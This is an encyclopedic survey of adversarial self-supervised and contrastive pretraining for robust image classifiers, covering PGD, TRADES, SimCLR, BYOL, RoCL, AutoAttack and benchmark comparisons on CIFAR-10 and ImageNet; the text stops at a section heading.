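# Adversarial self-supervised and contrastive pretraining for robust representations

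## What is a robust representation, and how is it measured?

Adversarial self-supervised pretraining is a family of methods for training image-recognition networks to resist small malicious changes to their input, without human labels for the images. It combines two older techniques, adversarial training and self-supervised learning. Adversarial training exposes a network to attacked images while it learns, and normally uses labels such as "cat" or "truck" to work out which changes do harm. Self-supervised learning gives the network a task whose answer comes from the images themselves, such as recognising that two crops belong to one photograph. The practical reason for combining them is that labelling takes human effort, while unlabelled images are plentiful. Researchers study whether robustness learned without labels matches that of supervised adversarial training, and which part of the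 pretraining produces it.

Pretraining produces an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called its feature vector, or representation. An encoder doesn't classify images, so its accuracy under attack can't be measured on its own. Researchers therefore put a classifier on top, attack the combined network and count the images it still classifies correctly. They do this in several ways, which makes published results hard to compare, as Qi and Shah observed in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022), a survey of the field.

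### Adversarial examples and the role of the label

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. The usual formal definition appears in the work of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Take a classifier $g$ that correctly assigns the image $x$ to class $c$, a distance $d$ between images, and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. A valid image $z$ is adversarial for $x$ if

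$$d(x,z)\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_k\, g_k(z)\neq c .$$

Most experiments in this field measure distance by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and set the budget at 8/255. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may shift every one of them by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the scale. A person would normally assign the altered photograph to the same class as the original.

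To find such an image, an attacker who knows the network's weights can use projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from $x$, or from a random point within the budget around it, and repeats the step

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x^k}L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the true label and $L$ is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to $y$. The gradient gives the direction in which to move each pixel value to raise the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ clips any value that has left the budget. Although the attack has "descent" in its name, it performs gradient ascent on the loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of length $\epsilon$.

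Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this attack into a training method by writing robust learning as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the perturbed images the attack finds. In practice, each training round runs a few PGD steps against the current weights and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. With seven PGD steps per round on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues obtained a network with 87.3% clean accuracy (on unperturbed test images) and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. A comparable network trained only on clean images reached 95.2% clean accuracy, so the gain in robustness came with lower clean accuracy. When they trained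 with the weaker one-step attack at large budgets, the network overfitted to a narrow set of perturbations and showed no resistance to PGD.

Neither the inner maximisation nor the outer minimisation is defined without the label $y$. The maximisation uses $y$ to determine which direction is harmful. For a picture of a cat, the attack changes the pixels to lower the probability of "cat". The minimisation then uses $y$ as the answer the network should give for the perturbed picture.

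Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a variant called TRADES. Its loss is the ordinary classification loss on clean images plus a weighted penalty on the largest difference between the network's output for an image and its output for a copy perturbed within the budget. Only the classification loss needs the label, because the penalty compares two outputs of the same network. The multi-class formula in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are.

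### Learning features without labels

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced SimCLR, which many of the adversarial methods build on. SimCLR makes two random views of every image in a training batch by cropping and resizing it, distorting its colours and blurring it. The encoder turns each view into features, and a small network called the projection head maps those features to a vector $z$, which is used to compute the loss. After training, users discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

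The loss, InfoNCE, pulls views of the same image together and pushes views of different images apart. For two views $a$ and $b$ of one image it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_a,z_b)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_a,z_b)/\tau)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_a,z_i)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, the $z_i$ come from $N$ views of other images (the negatives), and the temperature $\tau$ controls how heavily the closest negatives weigh. The formula is the cross-entropy of a multiple-choice question: which of these $N+1$ candidates shares its source image with $a$? An encoder that mapped every image to one and the same vector would make all the similarities equal and leave the loss at $\log(N+1)$, the value for blind guessing. The negatives thus penalise this useless solution, which the literature calls collapse. SimCLR takes them from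 the current batch, which is why it needs large batches, as *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains.

BYOL, from *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), uses no negatives. It has two networks of the same design, called online and target. The online network receives one view of an image, and an added predictor uses its output to predict the vector that the target network produces from another view. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and target vectors after both are scaled to length one, which equals two minus twice their cosine similarity. Gradients update only the online weights $\theta$. The target weights $\xi$ are a moving average of the online weights, $\xi\leftarrow m\,\xi+(1-m)\,\theta$, where $m$ controls how slowly they change.

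That loss does not prevent collapse, since two constant outputs would match perfectly. Yet collapse does not happen in practice, and *Run Away From your Teacher* (2020) starts from this puzzle. *BYOL for Audio* (2021) attributes the stability, based on empirical evidence, to the combination of the predictor and the slowly moving target.

Masked image modeling hides patches of an image and trains the network, usually a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches), to reconstruct them from the visible patches. The loss measures reconstruction error, so the basic method uses neither pairs of views nor negatives. Qi and Shah point out that neighbouring patches resemble each other, so if the task is too easy, the network can fill the gaps from local similarity without learning much about the objects.

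### What replaces the label in the attack

An attacker can raise each of these losses without knowing what an image shows. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) does this for SimCLR by keeping the PGD step and replacing the supervised loss with InfoNCE. Starting from one view of an image, the attack changes the pixels within the budget to increase the loss, which moves the view's features away from those of the image's other view or towards those of other images. The network then mistakes one photograph for another, rather than a cat for a dog as under supervised PGD. Training pulls the attacked view back to the clean ones, and the paper calls this method RoCL (robust contrastive learning). With BYOL, the attack can only drive the online prediction away from the target's vector, because the loss includes no other images.

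Adversarial contrastive pretraining uses views of the same image in place of a label, both to define which perturbations are harmful and to supply the target toward which training pulls the attacked copy. These views are an imperfect substitute for a label because InfoNCE treats every other photograph as a negative, including photographs of the same class. A perturbation that makes one cat's features resemble another cat's therefore raises the pretraining loss, even though it would not harm a classifier that only has to tell cats from dogs.

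The general problem has two stages, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, write as follows:

$$\text{pretraining:}\quad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_{\text{pre}}(x+\delta,x;\theta)$$

$$\text{classifier:}\quad \min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(\phi(f_\theta(x)),y\big)$$

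Labels appear only in the second line, where training adjusts the linear classifier $\phi$ and leaves the encoder $f_\theta$ fixed. Fan and colleagues use the term "cross-task robustness transferability" for the requirement that an encoder trained to resist attacks on one task also resist them on another.

A representation is robust to the extent that attacks move its features little compared with the separation between classes. Suppose that no perturbation within the budget moves the feature vector $f(x)$ of an image $x$ by more than a distance $r$. A linear classifier gives each class $k$ the score $w_k\cdot f(x)+b_k$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an attack can change the gap between the scores of the correct class $y$ and a rival class $j$ by at most $\|w_y-w_j\|\,r$. If the gap on the clean image exceeds this bound for every rival, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

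Stability alone is not enough, since a constant encoder has $r=0$ but separates no classes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same tension between stability and accuracy with a toy example, in which points lie on a line and their class switches every $\epsilon$. The ideal classifier makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can fool it on every one of them. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the points, with or without an attack, so it has higher robust accuracy than the ideal classifier.

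SimCLR computes InfoNCE on the output of the projection head, but the later classifier takes its input from the encoder beneath it. An attack can therefore change the encoder's features without raising the pretraining loss, as long as the projection head cancels the change. Low loss under attack during pretraining does not guarantee a small $r$ in the classification stage, so $r$ has to be measured experimentally.

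### Three ways to test an encoder

The linear probe is the strictest of the common protocols. The experimenter freezes the encoder, trains a linear classifier on its features using labeled clean images, and then attacks the encoder and classifier together. For a ResNet-18, the standard network in these experiments, a ten-class classifier has 5,130 parameters, compared with roughly 11 million in the encoder. Because the classifier is so small and is not trained on adversarial examples, nearly all the robustness measured must come from the pretrained features.

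An adversarial linear probe also freezes the encoder but trains the classifier on adversarial examples, which PGD generates by attacking the whole network using the true labels. The classifier can learn to rely on stable features more than fragile ones. The probe can therefore make use of robust features in the representation that a classifier trained only on clean images would not have singled out. Kim and colleagues, who proposed it, found that it raised RoCL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 40.27% to 47.69% under 20-step PGD, while clean accuracy fell from 83.71% to 80.43%. When Fan and colleagues evaluated RoCL, the ordinary linear probe gave a similar robust accuracy, 39.54%, but the adversarial one reached only 43.11%. This gap of four to five points between the papers may come from different settings in the extra training stage.

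Adversarial full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained encoder and runs supervised adversarial training on the whole network, so the labels can change every weight. A good score shows that the encoder was a good starting point, but not how much of the final robustness it already had. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, treat linear probes as the primary measure because the labels used in evaluation should not alter an encoder meant to be learned without labels. They report adversarial full fine-tuning as a looser, secondary test. Like Fan and colleagues, they leave out full fine-tuning on clean images because it does not yield a robust model.

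The choice of protocol can also favour one kind of pretraining over another. According to Qi and Shah, masked reconstruction tends to do well under full fine-tuning, and contrastive features do better under a linear probe. Their remark concerns clean accuracy, but it is a reason to be cautious about comparing the two under a single protocol.

### Why the attack used for testing matters

Even if a network resists one attack, a better attack might fool it. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and it means little without the name of the attack.

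Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own type of network. Croce and Hein tested one of the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 models with a stronger set of attacks and measured a robust accuracy of 44.04%, three points below the reported 47.04%. Other defences fell much further, one from a reported 66.9% to 26.93% and another from 31.4% to zero.

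Croce and Hein trace such failures to two features of the standard attack. PGD uses a fixed step size, and its loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so that additional steps bring little. The second trouble lies in the cross-entropy loss. If $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the corresponding probability, the gradient that guides the attack is

$$\nabla_x \text{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

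When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to one and all the other probabilities are close to zero. Every term then shrinks, and the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. Without a gradient, PGD has no direction to move in, so it stops and the network appears robust. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients had vanished at almost every pixel. They divided the scores by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, and PGD worked again.

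Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 defended models, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended models, therefore lists the best known estimate for each model alongside its AutoAttack result, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation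 via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

The same problem also affects self-supervised methods. Fan and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 in five ways and tested each encoder on CIFAR-10 with both attacks. They used supervised adversarial training; RoCL; ACL, another adversarial version of SimCLR; AP-DPE, an earlier method without a contrastive loss; and their own AdvCL, which adds more views and pseudo-labels from clustering. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at a budget of 8/255.

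| Pretraining | Linear probe, 20-step PGD | Linear probe, AutoAttack | Adversarial full fine-tuning, 20-step PGD | Adversarial full fine-tuning, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 44.40 | 42.22 | 49.89 | 46.19 |
| AP-DPE | 18.22 | 16.07 | 51.52 | 48.13 |
| RoCL | 39.54 | 28.38 | 51.35 | 47.88 |
| ACL | 42.87 | 39.13 | 52.82 | 49.27 |
| AdvCL | 50.45 | 42.57 | 52.77 | 49.77 |

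The four label-free methods' AutoAttack scores span more than 26 points with a linear probe, but less than two after adversarial full fine-tuning. AP-DPE, by far the weakest under the probe, finishes slightly ahead of RoCL after fine-tuning. All four end above the network that began with supervised adversarial training, so the starting point has some value, but the final scores are a poor measure of how robust each encoder was when its pretraining ended.

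Measured robustness also depends on the attack. RoCL's linear probe loses 11 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, while ACL loses fewer than four and the supervised encoder about two. AdvCL leads the supervised encoder by six points under PGD but by only a third of a point under AutoAttack, so PGD results alone would make label-free pretraining look clearly better on this test when the two are nearly tied. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RoCL's accuracy drops by more than half, from 18.79% to 8.66%.

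Running the same attack for longer would not have exposed the problem. When Kim and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps against RoCL from 20 to 100, its robust accuracy fell only from 40.27% to 39.74%. They took this as a sign of robustness, but a stalled attack would give the same result. The linear probe cannot be the whole explanation, because the supervised encoder and AP-DPE lost only about two points each under the same procedure. Something in RoCL's features seems to hinder PGD in particular. This effect largely disappears after adversarial full fine-tuning changes the encoder, and the gap between the two attacks is then about three and a half points, similar to the gap for the other methods.

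## Does ordinary self-supervised learning give any robustness?

RoCL pretrains on adversarially perturbed images. As a control, Kim and colleagues pretrained the same network on CIFAR-10 without attacks, using ordinary SimCLR. With a linear classifier, the SimCLR ResNet-18 reached 91.25% clean accuracy but only 0.63% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 40.27% for RoCL. An ordinary supervised network had 92.82% clean accuracy and 0.00% under attack. With the larger ResNet-50, SimCLR's robust accuracy fell to 0.07%.

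Contrastive pretraining without attacks gives practically no robustness at the usual budget. Researchers who compare it with ordinary supervised training mostly use much smaller budgets, at which both kinds of network still classify some images correctly. They disagree about which kind does better.

### Eight networks on ImageNet

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one. All eight are ResNet-50s trained on the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs, and none was trained on adversarial examples. The study covers only "discriminative" methods, which learn by comparing views of images, so it leaves out networks pretrained by masked reconstruction.

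Besides SimCLR and BYOL, the paper tests five other methods. MoCoV3 combines InfoNCE with a predictor and a slowly updated second network, as in BYOL. DINO trains one network to match the output of another, and SwAV assigns different views of an image to the same cluster. Barlow Twins and VICReg prevent collapse by making the components of the feature vector uncorrelated.

Each network was tested against 34 attacks. Eighteen compute a separate perturbation for every image. The other sixteen use a universal perturbation, a single pattern designed to fool the network on as many images as possible. For FGSM and PGD, the $\ell_\infty$ budgets were 0.25/255 and 1/255, which are 1/32 and 1/8 of the usual 8/255. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent.

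| Pretraining | Clean | FGSM, 0.25/255 | 20-step PGD, 1/255 | Carlini-Wagner | Mean of 34 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.57 | 42.67 | 1.06 | 0.02 | 40.53 |
| BYOL | 74.57 | 39.41 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 38.94 |
| VICReg | 71.26 | 42.42 | 1.50 | 0.19 | 36.98 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.20 | 42.41 | 1.48 | 0.18 | 36.48 |
| Supervised | 76.13 | 38.83 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 34.50 |
| DINO | 75.28 | 24.68 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 34.16 |
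| SwAV | 75.27 | 24.71 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 32.56 |
| SimCLR | 68.90 | 24.29 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 32.10 |

On ImageNet, four of the seven self-supervised models tested by Çağatan and colleagues have higher average accuracy under attack than the supervised network, and three have lower. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that self-supervised models are consistently more robust. SimCLR has the lowest average accuracy under attack, but it also has the lowest clean accuracy. It loses 53% of its clean accuracy, while the supervised network loses 55%, so SimCLR does slightly better on relative loss.

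Most of the self-supervised advantage comes from the universal perturbations. MoCoV3 averages 47.82% under these and the supervised network averages 37.99%, a gap of almost ten points. The gap is less than three points under the attacks computed for each image, where MoCoV3 averages 34.04% and the supervised network 31.39%.

It is hard to tell which part of the pretraining objective puts MoCoV3 in the lead. It loses 46% of its clean accuracy over the 34 attacks, compared with 52% for MoCoV2 and 71% for MoCoV1. The paper credits the nonlinear projection head added in the second version, the predictor added in the third, and the slowly moving network. All three versions have the slowly moving network, so it can't explain the differences between them. The versions also differ in augmentation and batch size.

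Tests on variants of BYOL separate these last two factors a little better. Cutting the batch size to 128 raised the average loss only from 48% to 49%, while removing the colour distortions raised it to 55%.

### How attack strength changes the result

BYOL's accuracy depends heavily on the attack and its budget. Under FGSM, a one-step attack, it keeps 39.41% at 0.25/255 and 13.47% at 1/255. At the larger budget, PGD leaves 0.65% after twenty steps and 0.50% after forty. The Carlini-Wagner attack leaves 0.02%, but it searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake instead of staying within a fixed budget. Its result therefore shows that adversarial examples exist for nearly every image, but not how close they are to the originals. PGD at 1/255 is better evidence of closeness, and it leaves every network in the table at 1.5% or less.

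The average over 34 attacks hides this collapse because it includes weak attacks. BYOL still scores 72.50% under an attack that changes a single pixel, and an attack called TAP lowers its accuracy only from 74.57% to 74.36%. Under another attack, all eight networks score zero. Adding more weak attacks would raise every network's average without making any network harder to fool. AutoAttack avoids this problem by taking the worst result for each image.

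Even the PGD results at the smaller budget look too high. At 0.25/255, BYOL kept 39.63% accuracy after 20 steps and 39.82% after 40, so both were slightly weaker attacks than single-step FGSM. A well-tuned iterative attack should be at least as strong as a single step, and a step size too large for this budget could explain why these were not. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, attacked a BYOL ResNet-50 at the same budget and measured 32.61% accuracy under PGD and 17.34% under AutoAttack, which is less than half the accuracy reported under FGSM.

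### Why fine-tuning shrinks the advantage

Çağatan and colleagues also transferred the eight encoders to nine smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10 and collections of aircraft, flowers and pets. Under a linear probe, all seven self-supervised encoders had higher average accuracy under attack (32.35% to 40.31%) than the supervised one (31.15%).

Fine-tuning the whole network on clean images shrank the advantage. The supervised network rose to 47.63%. Five of the self-supervised networks remained ahead of it, but three by about half a point or less, and MoCoV3's lead fell from nine points to four.

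A frozen encoder keeps its pretrained features unchanged on the new task, so the networks that lost the most accuracy under attack on ImageNet also lost the most after transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Fine-tuning can change every weight, and it trains all eight networks on the same task with the same labels. For attacks computed per image, the rank correlation with the ImageNet results was 0.79 under the linear probe and only 0.12 after fine-tuning. These attacks are computed from the gradients of the final network, so pretraining affects them only to the extent that its effects survive fine-tuning.

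The correlation stayed high for universal perturbations, at 0.88. Several of these attacks target the early layers, which detect simple features such as edges and change little during fine-tuning.

The evidence is weaker for the fine-tuned networks than for the frozen ones. The paper's appendix lists the same results for the 18 per-image attacks on at least five of the nine datasets, and these match the linear-probe results on the aircraft dataset. The averages evidently come from other data, but readers can't check them against the results for individual attacks.

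Çağatan and colleagues also asked whether the encoder or the classifier on top of it was responsible for the mistakes. They compared how far FGSM turns the vector of class scores $l$ with how far it turns the feature vector $f$:

$$D=\frac{\mathrm{mean}\,\big(1-\cos(l,\,l_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\mathrm{mean}\,\big(1-\cos(f,\,f_{\text{adv}})\big)} .$$

A large $D$ means the classifier amplifies a modest change in the features. On CIFAR-10 with frozen encoders, SwAV had $D=3.1$ and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had $D=1.5$ and lost 58%. A regression on $D$ and a similar ratio for the size of the shift explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss, depending on the dataset. After fine-tuning, it explained 5% to 52%. This is consistent with the idea that a linear classifier on fixed features can do little to compensate for unstable directions, whereas fine-tuning can adjust the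 encoder and classifier together. But a regression with two predictors can easily fit data from only eight networks, so the result is suggestive at best.

In the same CIFAR-10 test, the self-supervised encoders' lead under a linear probe holds on average, but not in every case. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, the frozen supervised encoder kept 42.8%, while the seven self-supervised encoders kept between 19.4% and 37.9%.

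The advantage largely disappears in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, and becomes erratic in detection, where it draws boxes around objects. On the Pascal VOC segmentation dataset, with frozen encoders, attacks reduced the overlap between predicted and true regions by 73% to 78% for all eight networks. The supervised encoder ranked in the middle of the group on the INRIA person-detection dataset and last on COCO, a larger detection dataset, just behind SimCLR. The authors suspect that the attacks mainly exploit the large task-specific modules on top of the encoder, so the choice of pretraining would matter less.

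### Do the studies contradict each other?

Gupta and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about contrastive learning, and Çağatan and colleagues say their own results contradict it. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models.

The main experiment by Gupta and colleagues was more tightly controlled than a comparison of downloaded networks. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 in three ways, each for 1,000 epochs with nearly the same augmentations, and averaged five runs. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, networks trained on labels with cross-entropy reached 18.6% accuracy. Those trained with a contrastive loss that uses labels to pull together all images of a class reached 24.3%, and those trained with ordinary self-supervised contrastive learning reached 13.7%. On CIFAR-100, self-supervised learning again came last, with 8.7% against 13.6% for cross-entropy.

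When the same authors tested published ImageNet networks, they got results similar to the later study's. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, BYOL kept 39.40%, the supervised network 38.20%, SimCLR 24.33% and SwAV 23.35%. Çağatan and colleagues obtained 39.41%, 38.83%, 24.29% and 24.71%, respectively. The match also shows that their budgets, listed only as 0.25 and 1, are in units of 1/255. In both studies, BYOL does slightly better than supervised training, and SimCLR and SwAV do much worse. The later study is more favourable to self-supervision because it adds MoCoV3, VICReg and Barlow Twins and averages over universal perturbations.

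The explanations conflict more than the measurements do. Gupta and colleagues attribute the lower robustness of self-supervised networks to false negatives, which are images of the same class that InfoNCE pushes apart. With very many negatives, the loss encourages the encoder to spread all images evenly over a sphere. Each class then occupies a wide region, so more of its images lie near a boundary, where a small perturbation can push them across. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between classes was 1.19 times the distance within a class for the self-supervised network, and 1.98 times for the one trained with a supervised contrastive loss. To test their explanation, they removed likely false negatives during training, which closed up to 68% of the robustness gap to supervised learning.

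False negatives may therefore explain part of SimCLR's weakness, but they don't explain how the other methods rank. In the later study, MoCoV3 is the most robust ResNet-50 on average even though it uses negatives, and DINO is among the weakest without them. Çağatan and colleagues also measured distances between and within classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful relation to robustness. Using labels in the contrastive loss doesn't always help either, since on CIFAR-100 it gave 11.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than plain cross-entropy.

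The network's architecture can also change how training methods rank in robustness. When Gupta and colleagues attacked vision transformers with PGD at 1/255, the supervised one kept 27.53% accuracy, DINO 14.14% and MoCoV3 2.42%. The later study tested self-supervised transformers but no supervised one for comparison.

Two results on CIFAR-10 still directly contradict each other. Kim and colleagues attacked ResNet-50s with perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 0.25, and measured 25.13% accuracy for SimCLR and 13.42% for ordinary supervised training. With the same limit, Gupta and colleagues measured 8.3% for the self-supervised network and 15.7% for the supervised one. Kim's group did not give its ordinary supervised baseline the augmentations used for SimCLR, which may explain part of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because supervised training did better in the same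 group's ResNet-18 tests, with 20.77% against 15.30% for SimCLR.

Mehlman and Narayanan (2025) find that self-supervised features are more resistant to perturbation than supervised ones. A classifier using these features could still be less robust, because even a smaller shift in the features can change its prediction if the classes lie closer together.

### What "more robust" means here

Another measure of robustness is the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction. By this measure, some self-supervised networks are probably more robust than supervised ones, since they keep more accuracy at the smallest budgets. But the difference exists only for very small perturbations. At 1/255, PGD with 40 steps fooled MoCoV3 on about 99% of the images it had classified correctly, and the supervised network on more than 99%. At 8/255, both would have about zero accuracy.

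The differences are clearest at a perturbation budget of 0.25/255, which is a quarter of one pixel intensity level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the attacked image would round the perturbation away.

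## Do self-supervised side tasks help supervised adversarial training?

Ordinary self-supervised learning leaves a network almost defenceless against adversarial attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The first researchers to use it against such attacks therefore kept supervised adversarial training and added a task that needs no labels. Some trained on both tasks at once, while others pretrained on the label-free task first. Both approaches raised robust accuracy under PGD by several percentage points, but the studies disagree about why, and the gain is smaller over stronger baselines.

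### Puzzles made from images

The additional tasks are puzzles whose answers come from the image itself. In rotation prediction, the network classifies whether an image was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Jigsaw cuts the image into a grid and shuffles the pieces into one of a fixed set of orders, and the network identifies the order. Selfie hides a few patches, and the network picks the patch that belongs in each gap. It resembles masked image modeling, except that the network chooses among patches instead of reconstructing pixels. All three are classification problems with a cross-entropy loss, so PGD can attack them the same way it attacks a labelled task.

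Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added rotation prediction to supervised adversarial training. They argued that a network can often recognise a zebra by its texture, but needs the animal's shape to tell which way up it is. Their training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(y,\,p(y\mid x_{\text{adv}});\theta\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{side}}(x_{\text{adv}};\theta),$$

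$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{side}}(x;\theta)=\frac14\sum_{r\in\{0^\circ,90^\circ,180^\circ,270^\circ\}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(r,\,p_{\text{rot}}(r\mid R_r(x));\theta\big).$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial example that PGD finds, $R_r(x)$ is the image rotated by the angle $r$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the side task. With $\lambda=0$, the loss is the same as in supervised adversarial training. The side loss doesn't use the label $y$. Its predictions $p_{\text{rot}}$ come from a second small output layer on the same encoder, so training on the side loss also changes the features the classifier uses.

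### What rotation prediction added

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda=0.5$. They used a ten-step PGD attack that raised the classification and rotation losses together during training, but attacked only the classifier during testing. Rotation prediction increased robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 44.8% to 50.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. The gain in robust accuracy grew with the size of the test perturbations.

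Increasing PGD to 100 steps left both robust accuracies unchanged. A stalled attack would give the same result, so the group also tried SPSA, which doesn't use the network's gradients. It lowered accuracy no more than PGD did. This makes it less likely that the gain came from gradients that mislead PGD, although SPSA is only one alternative attack.

Rotation prediction helped much less when Hendrycks and colleagues added it to TRADES than when they added it to plain PGD training. Their best network with both techniques was 7.79 points more robust than one trained with plain PGD, but only 1.22 points more robust than one trained with TRADES alone. TRADES evidently provides most of the robustness that rotation prediction added to plain PGD training.

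Rotated images alone are not enough to help. In a separate test with fog, blur and other ordinary corruptions, adding them to normal training without having the network predict the angle lowered average accuracy from 72.3% to 63.7%. When the network also had to predict the angle, accuracy rose to 76.9%.

### Pretraining on the puzzles

*Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) moved the puzzles into a separate pretraining stage. The team pretrained on the CIFAR-10 training images without labels, copied the weights into the first three blocks of a ResNet-50v2, and then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network on the same images with labels. They compared pretraining on clean images with pretraining on adversarial examples built to raise the puzzle's loss. The table gives the final robust accuracy in percent under 20-step PGD. The paper gives the perturbation budget as 8/225,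 evidently a misprint for 8/255.

| Pretraining | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.22 | 47.22 | 47.22 |
| On clean images | 50.42 | 50.95 | 50.94 |
| On adversarial examples | 51.05 | 50.40 | 49.61 |

The abstract reports a 3.83-point gain from adversarial pretraining, which is the difference between adversarial Selfie pretraining and no pretraining. Clean Selfie pretraining provides 3.20 of those points. For rotation and jigsaw, adversarial pretraining made the final network slightly less robust than clean pretraining did. These differences are also close to the noise, since another table in the paper lists the adversarially pretrained jigsaw network at 48.83% instead of 49.61%.

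Adversarial pretraining made the features somewhat robust before fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues froze the pretrained blocks and trained the rest of the network on clean labelled images, robust accuracy was 6.30% for Selfie, 18.22% for rotation and 2.68% for jigsaw. Training the unfrozen part adversarially instead raised these figures to 37.65%, 45.10% and 32.59%. But fine-tuning the whole network on clean images reduced robust accuracy to zero in every case, so labelled training can evidently erase the robustness gained in pretraining.

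Chen and colleagues adversarially pretrained three ResNet-50v2 networks, one on each puzzle, fine-tuned each with adversarial training, and averaged their predictions. This ensemble gave the paper's best result, 86.04% clean and 54.64% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The networks had partly different weaknesses. Adversarial examples built against the Selfie network fooled it 48.95% of the time, but the rotation network only 38.92% of the time. Averaging can help whenever networks make different mistakes, for whatever reason, so the ensemble's 3.59-point gain over the best single network doesn't measure the value of pretraining.

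AP-DPE, the method that Fan and colleagues later tested, is a different kind of ensemble. It pretrains one shared encoder on all three puzzles and adds the term

$$g=\log\det(G^{\top}G),$$

where each column of $G$ is the normalised gradient of one puzzle's loss with respect to the input. The term reaches its maximum of zero when the gradients are perpendicular, which means that the puzzles are sensitive to different changes in the image. After fine-tuning, AP-DPE reached 83.00% clean and 52.22% robust accuracy. Joint pretraining without the extra term gave 84.44% and 49.53%, so its robust accuracy was below that of Selfie alone.

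Chen and colleagues also compared adversarial rotation pretraining with the side loss of Hendrycks and colleagues. Pretraining gave 1.97 points more clean accuracy but 0.74 points less robust accuracy under PGD. It did 1.03 to 6.53 points better on all 12 attacks that neither method had used in training.

### Where the side task enters

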